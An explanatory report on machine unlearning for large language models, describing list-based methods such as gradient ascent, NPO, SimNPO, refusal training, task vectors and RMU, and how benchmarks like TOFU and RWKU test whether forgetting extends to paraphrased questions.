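# Unlearning from a list of examples, and why it may not reach paraphrases

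## What does it mean to unlearn a list of examples?

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine learning that tries to make a trained model lose something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Early work dealt with small models and was motivated in large part by European privacy law. The research has since spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Most methods for these models start with a fixed list of texts, or of questions and answers, and train the model further until it stops producing them. This report calls the list-based approach "enumerative", which is not an established term.

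Whether a list of examples is enough depends on what the person asking for deletion wants removed from the model.

### What there is to delete

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

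p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

During training, an algorithm goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its calculation, so that the tokens that actually come next get a higher probability. After enough pages about the novelist Stephen King, a model given the prompt "Stephen King was born in" will put much of its probability on "1947" and some on "Portland", his birthplace. Saying that the model knows King's birth year means little more than that it gives the right answer a high probability when a prompt calls for the year.

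Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of texts. Each step shifts the parameters slightly to make chosen continuations more probable or, with the sign reversed, less probable. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can cleanly locate one training example among a model's parameters and delete it, as they could with a record in a database. The same parameters serve many sentences, so a change aimed at one sentence can disturb others. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that fine-tuning may suppress a behaviour and often weakens unrelated abilities as well.

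People ask for deletion anyway, for several reasons. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets individuals demand, with exceptions, that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read it as also covering models trained on the data, although Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still debated. Publishers and artists may object that a developer trained on their work without permission. Others want to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons. *ConceptGuard* (2026), which introduces an unlearning benchmark, gives two reasons for dealing with such knowledge after training: developers have limited control over what web-scale data contains, and filtering out a subject with both harmful and harmless uses would also remove the harmless ones.

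*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) divides these motives into access revocation, where an owner wants data back, and model correction, where the developer wants to fix something undesirable in the model. An owner may need proof that the data no longer affects the model. Liu thinks people can accept a correction without formal guarantees if the model seems safe enough.

### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference

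The standard definitions come from work on access revocation. *From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses D for the whole training corpus, D_f for the forget set, which is the part to remove, and D_r for the retain set, which is everything else. A training algorithm A turns the corpus into the original model, M = A(D). Running A on the retain set alone gives the retrained reference, M_r = A(D_r). An unlearning procedure starts from M and the forget set, and should produce a model close to M_r with a fraction of the compute needed to train M_r.

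Exact unlearning requires the resulting model to be statistically identical to the reference model, which is trained without the forget set. Approximate unlearning, which covers most recent work on language models, requires only similar behaviour on the forget set and the retain set. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) informally describes the goal as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget set, with question-answering accuracy on that set comparable to that of a model trained without it.

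In practice, the retain set is only a small sample of everything else, on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The reference model often does not exist, because retraining a large model costs too much and outsiders usually cannot obtain the original corpus. Benchmark designers avoid this problem by working at a small scale. For TOFU, a widely used benchmark, they fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about invented authors, and trained a reference model on the retained questions alone.

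The reference may still predict some texts in the forget set well. In an online article about unlearning, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a line from Harry Potter: "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more". A model that had never seen the books could still predict much of that sentence, because it has read many others like it. Each listed text therefore has its own target value, which is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the text) that the reference would show on it. Training that pushes the loss above that value has gone too far. Since the target values are unknown without the reference, it is hard to tell when to stop.

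### Two requests under one name

"Undo the influence of these records" is a request about data, and a list of the records specifies it completely. The forget set and the training algorithm determine the reference model, apart from the randomness of training, so nobody needs to work out what the records are about.

A request that a model stop knowing some content covers anything with the same meaning, so a list of examples can only be a sample of what should be removed. Liu calls removing listed examples "example unlearning" and removing the content itself "concept" or "knowledge" unlearning. In his example of the latter, the *New York Times* could hand over every article it has published, but it could not list all the quotations and retellings of those articles elsewhere. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the same distinction between the Harry Potter books, which are a forget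 set, and Harry Potter, which is a concept. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) defines the forget set as a dataset that "approximates" the domain to be removed. A list can also include material the model doesn't remember. *Confess What You Know* (2026) attributes unlearning failures to a mismatch between the forget set and what the model remembers, and calls one of its two failure modes "out-of-knowledge" unlearning.

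Even a request to unlearn one fact is open-ended if the model must lose the fact itself, because a single statement has any number of paraphrases. The problem is therefore not limited to broad domains that nobody can enumerate, such as biosecurity, although Xu and colleagues distinguish these from specific, enumerable instances, such as clinical records.

Bogen and colleagues make a related distinction between removing training data and suppressing outputs, and they class most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression. Suppression demands less than "stop knowing". A filter that blocks every answer about King's age would count as suppression, even if the parameters still stored the year. Suppression can be hard to distinguish from a real loss of knowledge because most tests examine only the model's outputs.

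Much of the literature switches from one request to the other without comment. *ConceptGuard* reports that unlearning is commonly formulated as minimizing the *influence* of the forget set, while success is usually measured by whether *information* from the forget set can still be recovered. The goal and the measure agree only when that information appears nowhere else in the training data.

### The scope of a single fact

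The unlearning scope is everything the model should stop knowing, including wordings that are not on the list. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) defines this formally by treating each listed text as standing for a class of texts that belong with it. The unlearned model should assign any text in the class a probability close to zero relative to the original model's, and it should stay at least about as confident as the original on the retained data. The definition is hard to apply mainly because someone has to decide which texts belong in each class.

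*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on 200 famous people, uses "Forgetting Stephen King" as its sample target. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the kinds of question that can test such a target, including a multiple-choice item about his awards and a reversed question that gives a book and asks for its author. Forgetting everything about King is a large request, so this example uses only the fact that he was born in 1947. Suppose the list contains a single question with its answer, shown in the first row below. The other rows are other ways to reach the same fact.

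| Form | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Listed question | In what year was Stephen King born? | 1947 |
| Reworded question | What is Stephen King's year of birth? | 1947 |
| Fill-in-the-blank sentence | Stephen King (born September 21, ____) is an American novelist. | 1947 |
| Multiple-choice item | Stephen King was born in (a) 1937, (b) 1947, (c) 1957, (d) 1967. | (b) |
| Reversed question | Which American horror novelist was born on September 21, 1947? | Stephen King |
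| Dependent fact | How old did Stephen King turn in 1974, the year he published *Carrie*? | 27 |

The reworded question and the fill-in-the-blank sentence require the same token as the listed question. The multiple-choice item includes the year among its options, so the model only has to select it, and a blind guess is right one time in four. The reversed question gives the year and asks for the name, so a model could in principle become unable to produce "1947" after "Stephen King" and still name King when given the year. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) centers on the finding that mainstream unlearning methods rely strongly on the format of their training data.

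The dependent fact, that King was 27 when *Carrie* came out, doesn't mention his birth year but still reveals it, because anyone can subtract 27 from 1974 to get 1947. This is true whether the model calculates his age from the birth year or read it in a profile of him. A model that also forgot when *Carrie* came out would have forgotten too much, because the person who wanted the birth year removed never asked to remove that date, even though it is part of the same sum.

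Which of such consequences to include in the scope is partly a matter of choice. Xu and colleagues include logical entailments as well as paraphrases. Liu asks whether unlearning Joe Biden should include the colour of Biden's cat, and leaves the question open. Most people would probably draw the line in about the same place for a birth year, but not for hazardous knowledge. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and that removing all of it for that reason is likely to be too broad.

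### Why the retrained reference may still answer

Suppose the request is of the first kind. The forget set is one web page that gives King's year of birth, and the developer retrains the model without it. Thousands of other pages also give the year, so the retrained model will very likely answer "1947" to both the listed question and the reworded one. The procedure is still correct, because the page no longer has any influence on the model. To get a reference model that had not learned the year, the developer would have to find every page that states or implies it. Jin and colleagues compare that search to looking for a needle in a haystack, so their benchmark supplies only the target's name and no forget set.

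Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) carried out this kind of retraining in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then tested each model on the first 50 tokens of every training document, and kept the passages where the model could produce the second 25 tokens exactly when given the first 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could do this for 151,598 passages. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted passages verbatim.

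Near-duplicates were the main explanation. The team looked up only a small random selection of the surviving passages, because the search takes a lot of computation, and found near-duplicates of every one elsewhere in the corpus. One was a stock definition of dyslexia of the kind that websites copy from one another. A much stricter filter, which cut any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a deleted passage, reduced the share of passages that survived to about 1%, and many of those were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. That filter also removed roughly 31% of the training tokens.

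The experiment concerns exact text, so it does not measure how often facts or paraphrases survive. Facts probably survive more easily, because a birth year needs only a sentence somewhere in the corpus that states it, in any wording, while a verbatim continuation of 25 tokens needs a close copy. Bogen and colleagues describe a case from image generation that suggests the same. The developers of CommonCanvas trained it only on images under Creative Commons licences, without any unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still produce a recognizable Mickey because the training images include people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

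A correct answer to a paraphrase therefore means different things under the two requests. If the request was to remove King's birth year from the model, then answering "1947" to the reworded question is a failure, whichever document the year came from. If the request was to remove the influence of one page, the answer is a failure only if the reference would not have given it. The reference would still have given King's birth year, so a model that could no longer give it would fail to match the reference. But if a private person's date of birth appeared only in a single deleted record, the reference could get it right only by chance, and a confident correct answer would be good evidence that the record still influences the model.

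Benchmarks with invented facts avoid the difficulty. According to Jin and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote TOFU's question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, and a model learns about these people only by fine-tuning on the pairs. If the retained pairs do not repeat a fact, the reference has no other source for it, so an unlearned model that reveals the fact in response to a paraphrase fails under either request.

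For public facts the conflict remains, as the definitions of Xu and colleagues show. They separate a "real" forget set, which holds only verbatim samples from the corpus, from an "ideal" one that adds semantically equivalent variants, and they argue that effective unlearning has to cover the ideal set. (Read literally, their formula adds only variants that are absent from the corpus, so a paraphrase of a single listed statement on another training page would belong to neither set, but presumably they mean to include it.) They still judge success by comparison with a model retrained without the real set, because that is the most feasible reference in practice. A method cannot meet both that standard and that aim for King's birth year. If it covered the whole ideal set, the model would be unable to answer the reworded question, whereas the retrained model would answer it, having learned from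 all the other pages that give the year.

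## How do the standard list-based methods work?

Most of the standard methods share one objective, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as a sum of two losses:

total loss = average forget loss over D_f + λ × average retain loss over D_r

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this total as small as possible, and λ sets how much retention counts. Each step uses a few examples from the forget set and a few from the retain set. The software computes the gradient, which is how the total would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the total. The methods differ mainly in their forget loss.

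Let x be a listed question and y its listed answer. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to y after x, and p_ref the probability that the original model gave it. If the list holds plain texts, y is the text and x is empty. In the Stephen King example, x is the listed question about his year of birth and y is "1947". The reworded question is in neither set, so it contributes nothing to either average. The model's answer to it can change only because the model uses the same parameters to answer both questions.

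### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training minimizes −log p, the loss on the answer. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimizes log p instead:

L_GA = average of log p over D_f

Each step makes the listed answers less probable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that running the training backwards on the listed examples is meant to roughly undo what the model learned from them.

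The objective has no minimum, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Lowering the probability of "1947" from one in a billion to one in a trillion still improves the loss. The updates don't shrink either. Zhang and colleagues show that once a simple classifier has stopped predicting a listed label, the gradient for that label stays roughly the same size at every further step. For a two-label version with nearly unrelated inputs, they prove that the distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps.

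Zhang and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on TOFU, using Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained reference, so a high value means the test found no significant difference between them. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. Models trained too long this way produce repeated words or gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. People who use gradient ascent therefore stop early, but the right moment varies from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in it.

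### The two retain terms

The simpler of the two usual retain terms is the ordinary training loss, −log p, on questions and answers from the retain set. Gradient ascent combined with this term is called gradient difference, or GradDiff. Fan and colleagues compared gradient ascent alone with GradDiff on TOFU, with the same Llama model and 5% of the authors to forget. The original model scored 0.62 on TOFU's measure of remaining usefulness. Gradient ascent alone reduced the score to 0.00, and GradDiff reduced it to 0.56. Forget quality stayed far below 0.01 for both, so the retain term preserved much of the model's ability but did not make it resemble the reference.

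The other term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At each position in a retained text, it compares the current model's next-token predictions with the original model's, and it equals zero when they match. The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, and it always falls as that probability rises. The KL term instead penalizes the model for becoming either more or less confident than it was before.

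A retain term can also help with forgetting. Zhang and colleagues added the ordinary retain term to their own method on TOFU. As they raised its weight from 0 to 2, both forget quality and usefulness rose, but forget quality fell again between 2 and 5. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of a sensible answer while the forget term changes its facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong answers, as a model never trained on the fictional authors in TOFU would.

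Neither term refers to anything outside the retain set. If that set happened to include the reworded question about King, both terms would protect the answer "1947".

### Negative preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way of training chatbots on pairs of responses, one preferred and one dispreferred. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred response and treated each listed answer as a dispreferred one. The resulting method, negative preference optimization (NPO), has this forget loss:

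L_NPO = average over D_f of (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

The parameter β is a positive number the developer chooses. As p goes to zero, the loss approaches zero and cannot go lower, unlike the gradient ascent loss, which has no lower bound.

The gradient shows how the method slows down. Write r = log p − log p_ref for the change in the answer's log-probability since unlearning began. Then (p/p_ref)^β equals e^(βr), and the loss on one example is (2/β) × log(1 + e^(βr)). Its derivative with respect to r is

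(2/β) × βe^(βr) / (1 + e^(βr)) = 2e^(βr) / (1 + e^(βr))

Putting p^β/p_ref^β back in place of e^(βr), and multiplying top and bottom by p_ref^β, gives

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Since p_ref is fixed, any change in r is a change in log p, which gradient ascent pushes down. The NPO gradient for an example is therefore the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by w. At the start, p equals p_ref and w is 1, so NPO begins as gradient ascent. If β is very small, NPO becomes gradient ascent throughout training.

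Take β = 0.1, the value that Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, use in their comparison of unlearning methods. Suppose that the log-probability of a listed answer has fallen by 50 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Its probability is then e^(−50), or about 2 × 10^(−22), times what it was. With βr = −5, e^(−5) is about 0.0067, and

w = 2 × 0.0067 / 1.0067 ≈ 0.013

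The example now has about 75 times less effect on the parameters than it would under gradient ascent. The table gives the weight for other falls at the three values of β that Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tried when tuning NPO in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning methods.

| Fall in log p | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 nats | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.013 |
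| 50 nats | 0.15 | 0.013 | below 0.000001 |
| 100 nats | 0.013 | 0.00009 | below 0.000001 |

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a fall of 50 nats is less extreme than it sounds if the answer is long. Spread evenly over 50 tokens, it is a fall of one nat per token, which leaves each token with 37% of its former probability.

Both quantities in w, p and p_ref, are probabilities of the listed answer after the listed question. Suppose that training has lowered the log-probability of "1947" by 50 nats after the listed question but by only 2 nats after the reworded one. The weight is 0.013, and it would be the same if the drop after the reworded question had been 50 nats or zero. Training on an example therefore nearly stops once the model has suppressed the answer to the listed wording, regardless of how it responds to paraphrases. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the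 probability of the listed answer, which may eventually suppress the answer to paraphrases too, along with the model's other abilities.

"Nearly stops" needs some qualification. The weight scales the gradient, but the size of the step also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, and they point out that this makes it insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. So when a listed answer has a small weight, the step depends mostly on the retain set and the listed answers that the model has not yet suppressed. If there were no retain term and every listed answer had a weight of 0.013, AdamW could gradually restore part of the lost step size.

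The weight also never reaches zero. In the simplified setting where gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their original values in proportion to the number of steps, Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves them in proportion to the logarithm of that number. In their TOFU runs of ten epochs (passes through the forget set), forget quality levelled off and stayed there. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, tested NPO on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter books. The model's behaviour on the forget set hardly changed at first, then the model forgot briefly, and then it collapsed as it had under gradient ascent, but later. Their learning rates, which scale every step, were three and ten times the one in the TOFU runs, which may explain part of the difference. In practice, a developer picks a number of epochs in advance or watches the scores, because the loss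 does not show when to stop.

Dong and colleagues' own method, UNDIAL, trains the model toward a fixed target. It takes the original model's scores for the next token, subtracts a constant from the score of the listed token, and trains the model to reproduce the resulting probabilities. Training can then converge, but the target is computed from the listed text alone.

### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues object to NPO's use of the original model as its yardstick. NPO measures how far an answer has fallen, so it keeps pushing down an answer that the original model barely remembered, and it does not single out the answers that the model memorized most strongly. Their simplified version, SimNPO, drops p_ref and corrects for length. Let n be the number of tokens in the answer and q = p^(1/n), the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. In its usual form the loss is

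L_SimNPO = average over D_f of (2/β) × log(1 + q^β)

and the same derivation as before gives the weight (1/n) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β). What slows training down is now how improbable the listed answer is, however it got there. With β = 3.5, one of the values that Dorna and colleagues tried, the second factor is 0.82 when the tokens of the answer have an average probability of 0.9, and 0.0006 when the average is 0.1.

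On the 5% task in TOFU, Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO, with almost the same usefulness (0.58 and 0.57). NPO did worse on the shorter half of the answers, with a forget quality of 0.58 against 0.81 for the longer half, and SimNPO's correction for length addresses that gap. The correction doesn't address other wordings, because q is still measured on the listed answer to the listed question.

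### Training the model to refuse

Gradient ascent and its relatives specify only what the model should avoid. Refusal training supplies a replacement, such as "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model to give it after every listed question:

L_IDK = average of −log p(refusal | x) over D_f

This method trains the model on refusals with an ordinary loss, which can't fall below zero. As the probability of the refusal approaches 1, the loss approaches zero and the updates shrink. The method uses only the questions from the list, so nothing in the loss directly lowers the probability of "1947".

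Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal training can leave the listed answers highly probable, even on the listed questions. With Llama-2-7B and 5% of TOFU to forget, they combined refusal training with the ordinary retain term. They call the method "DPO", but the loss they print is the plain one above. The model's responses scored 37 out of 100 for overlap with the listed answers, slightly below the retrained reference's 40. But the probability of the listed answers, averaged over tokens, was still 87%, against 15% for the reference. The likely reason is that a refusal only has to be more probable than the answer at the first word. If the first token of a 40-token answer loses 5 nats of log-probability, the average over all 40 falls by only an eighth of a nat, and the model may continue the answer as readily as before once given the beginning.

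DPO proper trains on both the refusal, as the preferred response, and the listed answer, as the dispreferred one. Let m be the increase in the refusal's log-probability since the start of training, minus the increase in the listed answer's, both measured in nats and given the listed question. The loss on one example is (1/β) × log(1 + e^(−βm)), and its gradient is weighted by 1/(1 + e^(βm)). This weight is one half at the start and, with β = 0.1, about 0.007 once m reaches 50. Training therefore slows as m grows, and much of that growth can come from the refusal becoming more likely. If the original model gave the refusal a log-probability of −50, making the refusal nearly certain would raise m to about 50 even if the listed answer's log-probability had not fallen.

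Zhang and colleagues found that models trained in either of these ways also tend to respond to commonsense questions with some version of "I don't know." This is a form of over-forgetting, and it shows that refusal can spread beyond the list to questions the model should still answer.

### Subtracting a model that has overlearned the list

Two older methods first fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, meaning that it reproduces the listed texts almost mechanically. They then use the difference between this "reinforced" copy and the original to identify what to remove.

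Task-vector subtraction takes that difference in the parameters:

θ_unlearned = θ_original − (θ_reinforced − θ_original)

This method uses the list only to fine-tune a copy of the model until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. If overfitting moved a parameter from 0.30 to 0.34, subtracting the full change gives 0.26. The subtraction is a single step with no stopping point to choose, and the developer controls how strongly it acts by scaling the change. The right scale can be hard to find. Dong and colleagues tried the method on GPT-Neo, a small open model with 125 million parameters. A scale of 0.10 cut their measure of extractable training text from 0.202 to 0.035, but a score for the quality of the model's free writing fell from 0.718 to 0.017. On the news part of MUSE, Fan and colleagues found that the method increased the score for verbatim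 recall of the listed articles from 58 to 77, compared with 21 for the retrained reference.

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, uses the reinforced copy to change the model's predictions. Its aim was to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. Afterwards the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". The forget set was a list only in the loosest sense, as *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) puts it at 3.1 million tokens of the books and of discussions and blog posts about them. Eldan and Russinovich went on to fine-tune the model on generic replacements for what the books say. Wang and colleagues test a simpler variant that adjusts the probability of each possible next token directly:

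p_unlearned = p_original − α × (p_reinforced − p_original)

With α = 1, the setting they use, a token with a probability of 0.6 in the original and 0.9 in the reinforced copy ends up at 0.3. A token whose probability more than doubled would come out negative, so the software has to set it to zero. The formula works poorly when the original already gives the answer a high probability. If "1947" starts at 0.99, the reinforced copy can add at most 0.01, and the adjusted probability is still at least 0.98. This fits Wang and colleagues' result on the 5% task in TOFU, where the model had memorized the answers and its responses still scored 97 out of 100 for overlap with the listed answers.

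The adjustment applies to every prompt, including the reworded question about King. How much it lowers the probability of "1947" there depends on how much overfitting on the listed question also raised the reinforced copy's probability of "1947" after the reworded one, and no part of the fine-tuning trains for that.

### RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the model's answers alone and interferes with the calculation that leads to them. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long row of numbers for every token, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU picks one layer and a random vector u, and trains the model so that its activations on the listed texts land on a multiple of u:

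L_RMU = average over D_f of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + average over D_r of ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

Here x is the text up to a given token, h(x) is the current model's activations at that layer, h_ref(x) is the original model's, and c is a scale that the developer sets. The second term replaces the usual retain terms and keeps the activations on retained texts close to their original values. Dorna and colleagues used a 16-layer Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They tried layers 6, 11 and 16 and values of c from 1 to 100, and trained only the chosen layer and the two before it.

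After successful training, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless vector for every listed text, so they have little information for producing an answer. RMU has a definite target, so the push shrinks as the activations approach c·u. It was designed for WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where its forget set consists of documents on those subjects. The loss contains no particular answer, but the method still depends on the wording of the listed texts because the first term computes activations only for them. A paraphrase is scrambled too if the chosen layer represents it in much the same way as a listed text, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does.

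### Which of them are still standard

Nearly all these methods date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers still compare new methods with them. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) includes DPO toward "I don't know", NPO and SimNPO. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) uses NPO as a baseline, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) uses SimNPO, which it describes as working without a retain term. The survey *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve methods, including GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and DPO. Task vectors and the Who's Harry Potter method still appear in some 2025 comparisons, including that of Wang and colleagues, but neither is among the nine algorithms in OpenUnlearning.

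The best baseline depends on the scoring. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 tuning trials for each of eight methods on TOFU, using the 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 10% of the authors to be forgotten. They combined scores for forgetting and usefulness, with and without a "privacy" score that measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained reference on tests for whether a text was in the training data. They call plain refusal training IdkNLL and DPO toward a refusal IdkDPO. AltPO is a variant of DPO that trains the model to prefer a made-up but plausible answer.

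| Method | Combined score with privacy | Combined score without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff moves from last place to first when the privacy score is left out of the ranking. It suppresses the listed answers far below their level in the reference model, which was retrained without them. That is a success if the goal is to stop the model from knowing something, but a failure if the goal is to match the reference. SimNPO suppresses the answers only to about the reference's level. The ranking with privacy is somewhat unfair to the other methods, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings based only on forgetting and usefulness, reasoning that developers in practice have no retrained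 model to tune against.

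## How can one tell whether forgetting reaches a paraphrase?

The TOFU results so far come from the listed questions, which the methods trained on, so they show how far a method suppressed an answer to the original wording. To find out whether it also suppresses the answer when a question is reworded, a tester has to ask questions that are not on the list, score the replies, and work out what the scores would have been without unlearning.

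### TOFU and RWKU

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They gave GPT-4 preset attributes for each of 200 invented authors, such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions, and had it write 20 question-answer pairs per author, or 4,000 in total. In a trial version without preset attributes, the birth years clustered around 1975 and the book titles were full of "echoes" and "shadows", which would have made the answers easier to guess. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions), and the retain set covers the rest. The benchmark also includes questions about real authors and general world facts, to check for damage further from the list.

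RWKU uses real people as targets, whom Jin and colleagues chose by how often their Wikipedia pages were viewed. GPT-4 wrote test questions from those pages, and the team kept the ones that Llama-3-8B could answer. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about the targets: 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 ordinary questions, and 6,984 "adversarial" ones that use other means, such as role play or another language, to draw out the answer. Another 11,379 questions cover neighbouring knowledge, taken from the pages that each person's page links to.

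RWKU supplies no forget set, so developers usually have the original model write about the target and then train on that text. If the unlearned model still answers an RWKU question, the forgetting may have failed to carry over to a new wording, or the training text may never have mentioned the fact. In TOFU, by contrast, every fact to be forgotten is on the list, so a reworded question isolates the effect of wording. The standard TOFU scores don't include reworded questions, so testers have to write their own.

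### Four ways to score an answer

ROUGE-L recall compares the model's reply g with the correct answer a, word by word:

ROUGE-L recall = LCS(a, g) / number of words in a

LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. One TOFU question is about the genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro, and the listed answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". If the model gives that sentence but replaces "Historical Fiction" with "Romance", eight of the ten words match and the score is 0.8, although the answer is wrong. If it replies "Historical Fiction", the score is 0.2, although the answer is right. This is a particular problem with paraphrases because a reworded question tends to draw a reworded reply, which lowers the score even if the model has forgotten nothing.

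Answer probability does not depend on what the model happens to write. For a question q and an answer a of |a| tokens, it is

P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

with the same correction for length as in SimNPO. To test a paraphrase, one puts the reworded question in place of q. The score can reveal an answer that is still likely even though the model now refuses to give it. But it covers only one wording of the answer, usually the one on the list, and a method may have pushed down that wording more than others.

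Maini and colleagues designed the truth ratio to deal with this. GPT-4 rewrote each correct answer, giving ã, and also produced five false answers with the same general sentence structure. For Montenegro, the rewritten answer is that her "primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a false one has "Romance" instead. The truth ratio is

R = average of P(false answer | q)^(1/length) over the five false answers / P(ã | q)^(1/|ã|)

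Suppose the original model gives the rewritten answer a score of 0.60 and the false ones an average of 0.12, so that R = 0.2. If the model forgets the genre, both scores might end up at 0.20, making R = 1. If the method instead divides the length-corrected score of every sentence about Montenegro by 100, the scores become 0.006 and 0.0012. Answer probability has fallen sharply, but R is still 0.2 because the true answer still scores higher than the false ones by the same ratio. However, this test rewords only the answer and still uses the question q from the list.

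Forget quality, the p-value that the previous chapter used most, comes from comparing truth ratios between two models. One computes R for every question in the forget set, first with the unlearned model and then with the retrained reference. Let F_u(r) and F_ref(r) be the shares of questions with a truth ratio of at most r. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between them,

D = max over r of |F_u(r) − F_ref(r)|

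and converts it into the p-value. For Llama-2-7B with no unlearning and 20 authors to forget, the p-value is about 2 × 10^(−19).

A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the gap D. When D = 0.2, the p-value is about 0.4 for the 40 questions of the smallest task and about 0.0000002 for the 400 questions of the largest. A high forget quality on the smallest task is therefore weak evidence that the models match. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached 0.05 on that task, but *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports 0.99 for a later method. Forget quality covers only the listed questions, so a model could get a perfect value and still answer reworded ones.

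### What to compare the score with

A score on a paraphrase means little without the original model's score on the same paraphrase. Some wordings are harder than others, and a question that the original model often got wrong will look like successful forgetting. RWKU has a larger-scale example. Llama-3-8B had to be able to answer every question, so it started with a ROUGE-L recall of 76 out of 100 on the ordinary ones. Phi-3 Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, scored 47.4 on the same questions before any unlearning and 46.6 after refusal training. The second score alone could suggest that the model had half forgotten a person, but refusal training had lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

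The retrained reference supplies the other end of the scale. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 for ROUGE on TOFU questions before it had seen any of the invented authors, probably because the answers repeat so many words from the questions. Zero is therefore the wrong target. With all three scores measured on the same reworded questions, the share of knowledge that remains is roughly

(unlearned − reference) / (original − reference)

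If the original model scores 0.90, the reference 0.40 and the unlearned model 0.65, half of the original's lead over the reference remains. If the result is negative, the unlearned model does worse than the reference, which never had the information. On the two larger TOFU tasks, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* found that earlier methods scored far below the reference on ROUGE and concluded that most of their replies were nonsense. GradDiff also suppresses too much. It gets 0.97 on the forgetting score of Dorna and colleagues, where higher means less knowledge, while the reference gets 0.31.

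No retrained reference exists for RWKU. The best substitute is a set of questions that are nearly impossible to guess, so that a model without the relevant knowledge would score close to zero. TOFU's questions would not qualify. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning That Lasts* that many of them need only a yes or no, such as whether an author's books are available in other languages. They wrote their own 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Challenger disaster, with names, dates and places as answers.

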